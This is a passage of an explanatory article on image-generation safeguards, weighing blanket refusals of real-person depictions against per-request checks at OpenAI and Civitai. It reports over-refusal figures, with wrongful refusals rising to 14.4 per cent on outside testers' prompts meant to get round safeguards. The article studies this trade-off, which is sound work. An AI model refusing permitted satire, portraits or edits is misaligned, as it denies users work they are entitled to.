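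### The complaint about blanket refusals

Users complain that broad rules block satire, memorial portraits and harmless edits because a few people abuse the same tool. Some of OpenAI's 2025 figures support them. On prompts from outside testers trying to get round the safeguards, letting the chat model refuse requests, in addition to the other filters, cut unsafe results from 4.5 to 2.9 per cent but raised wrongful refusals from 5.9 to 14.4 per cent. On prompts meant to reflect real use, both rates changed little, with wrongful refusals rising from 0.4 to 0.7 per cent and unsafe results falling from 7.1 to 6.8 per cent. The later system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 give no rate of wrongful refusals, so readers cannot tell whether the lower rates of unsafe pictures came with more of them.

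Companies reply that they cannot investigate the circumstances of every request, and that a wrong approval harms somebody who never used the service. They can also correct a rule that proves too strict. OpenAI's Joanne Jang argues in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that changing policies after feedback "isn't failure". One of her readers asked whether people who are not public figures should also be able to opt out. A woman whose colleague has her photo may need this option more than a senator does, but enforcing it would require the service to store her face data and compare it with every upload.

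A blanket ban on depicting real people is easier to justify for a site that hosts models than for one that generates images. Civitai's ban also removed harmless models, including any that people had made of themselves, but anyone who downloads a model can make anything with it, and the site can't see the results. A service that generates images can check each request and each result, so there is less reason for it to refuse every picture of a real person. An actor who wants her fans to make posters of her could record her consent with such a service, which could then allow the posters and refuse nudes.
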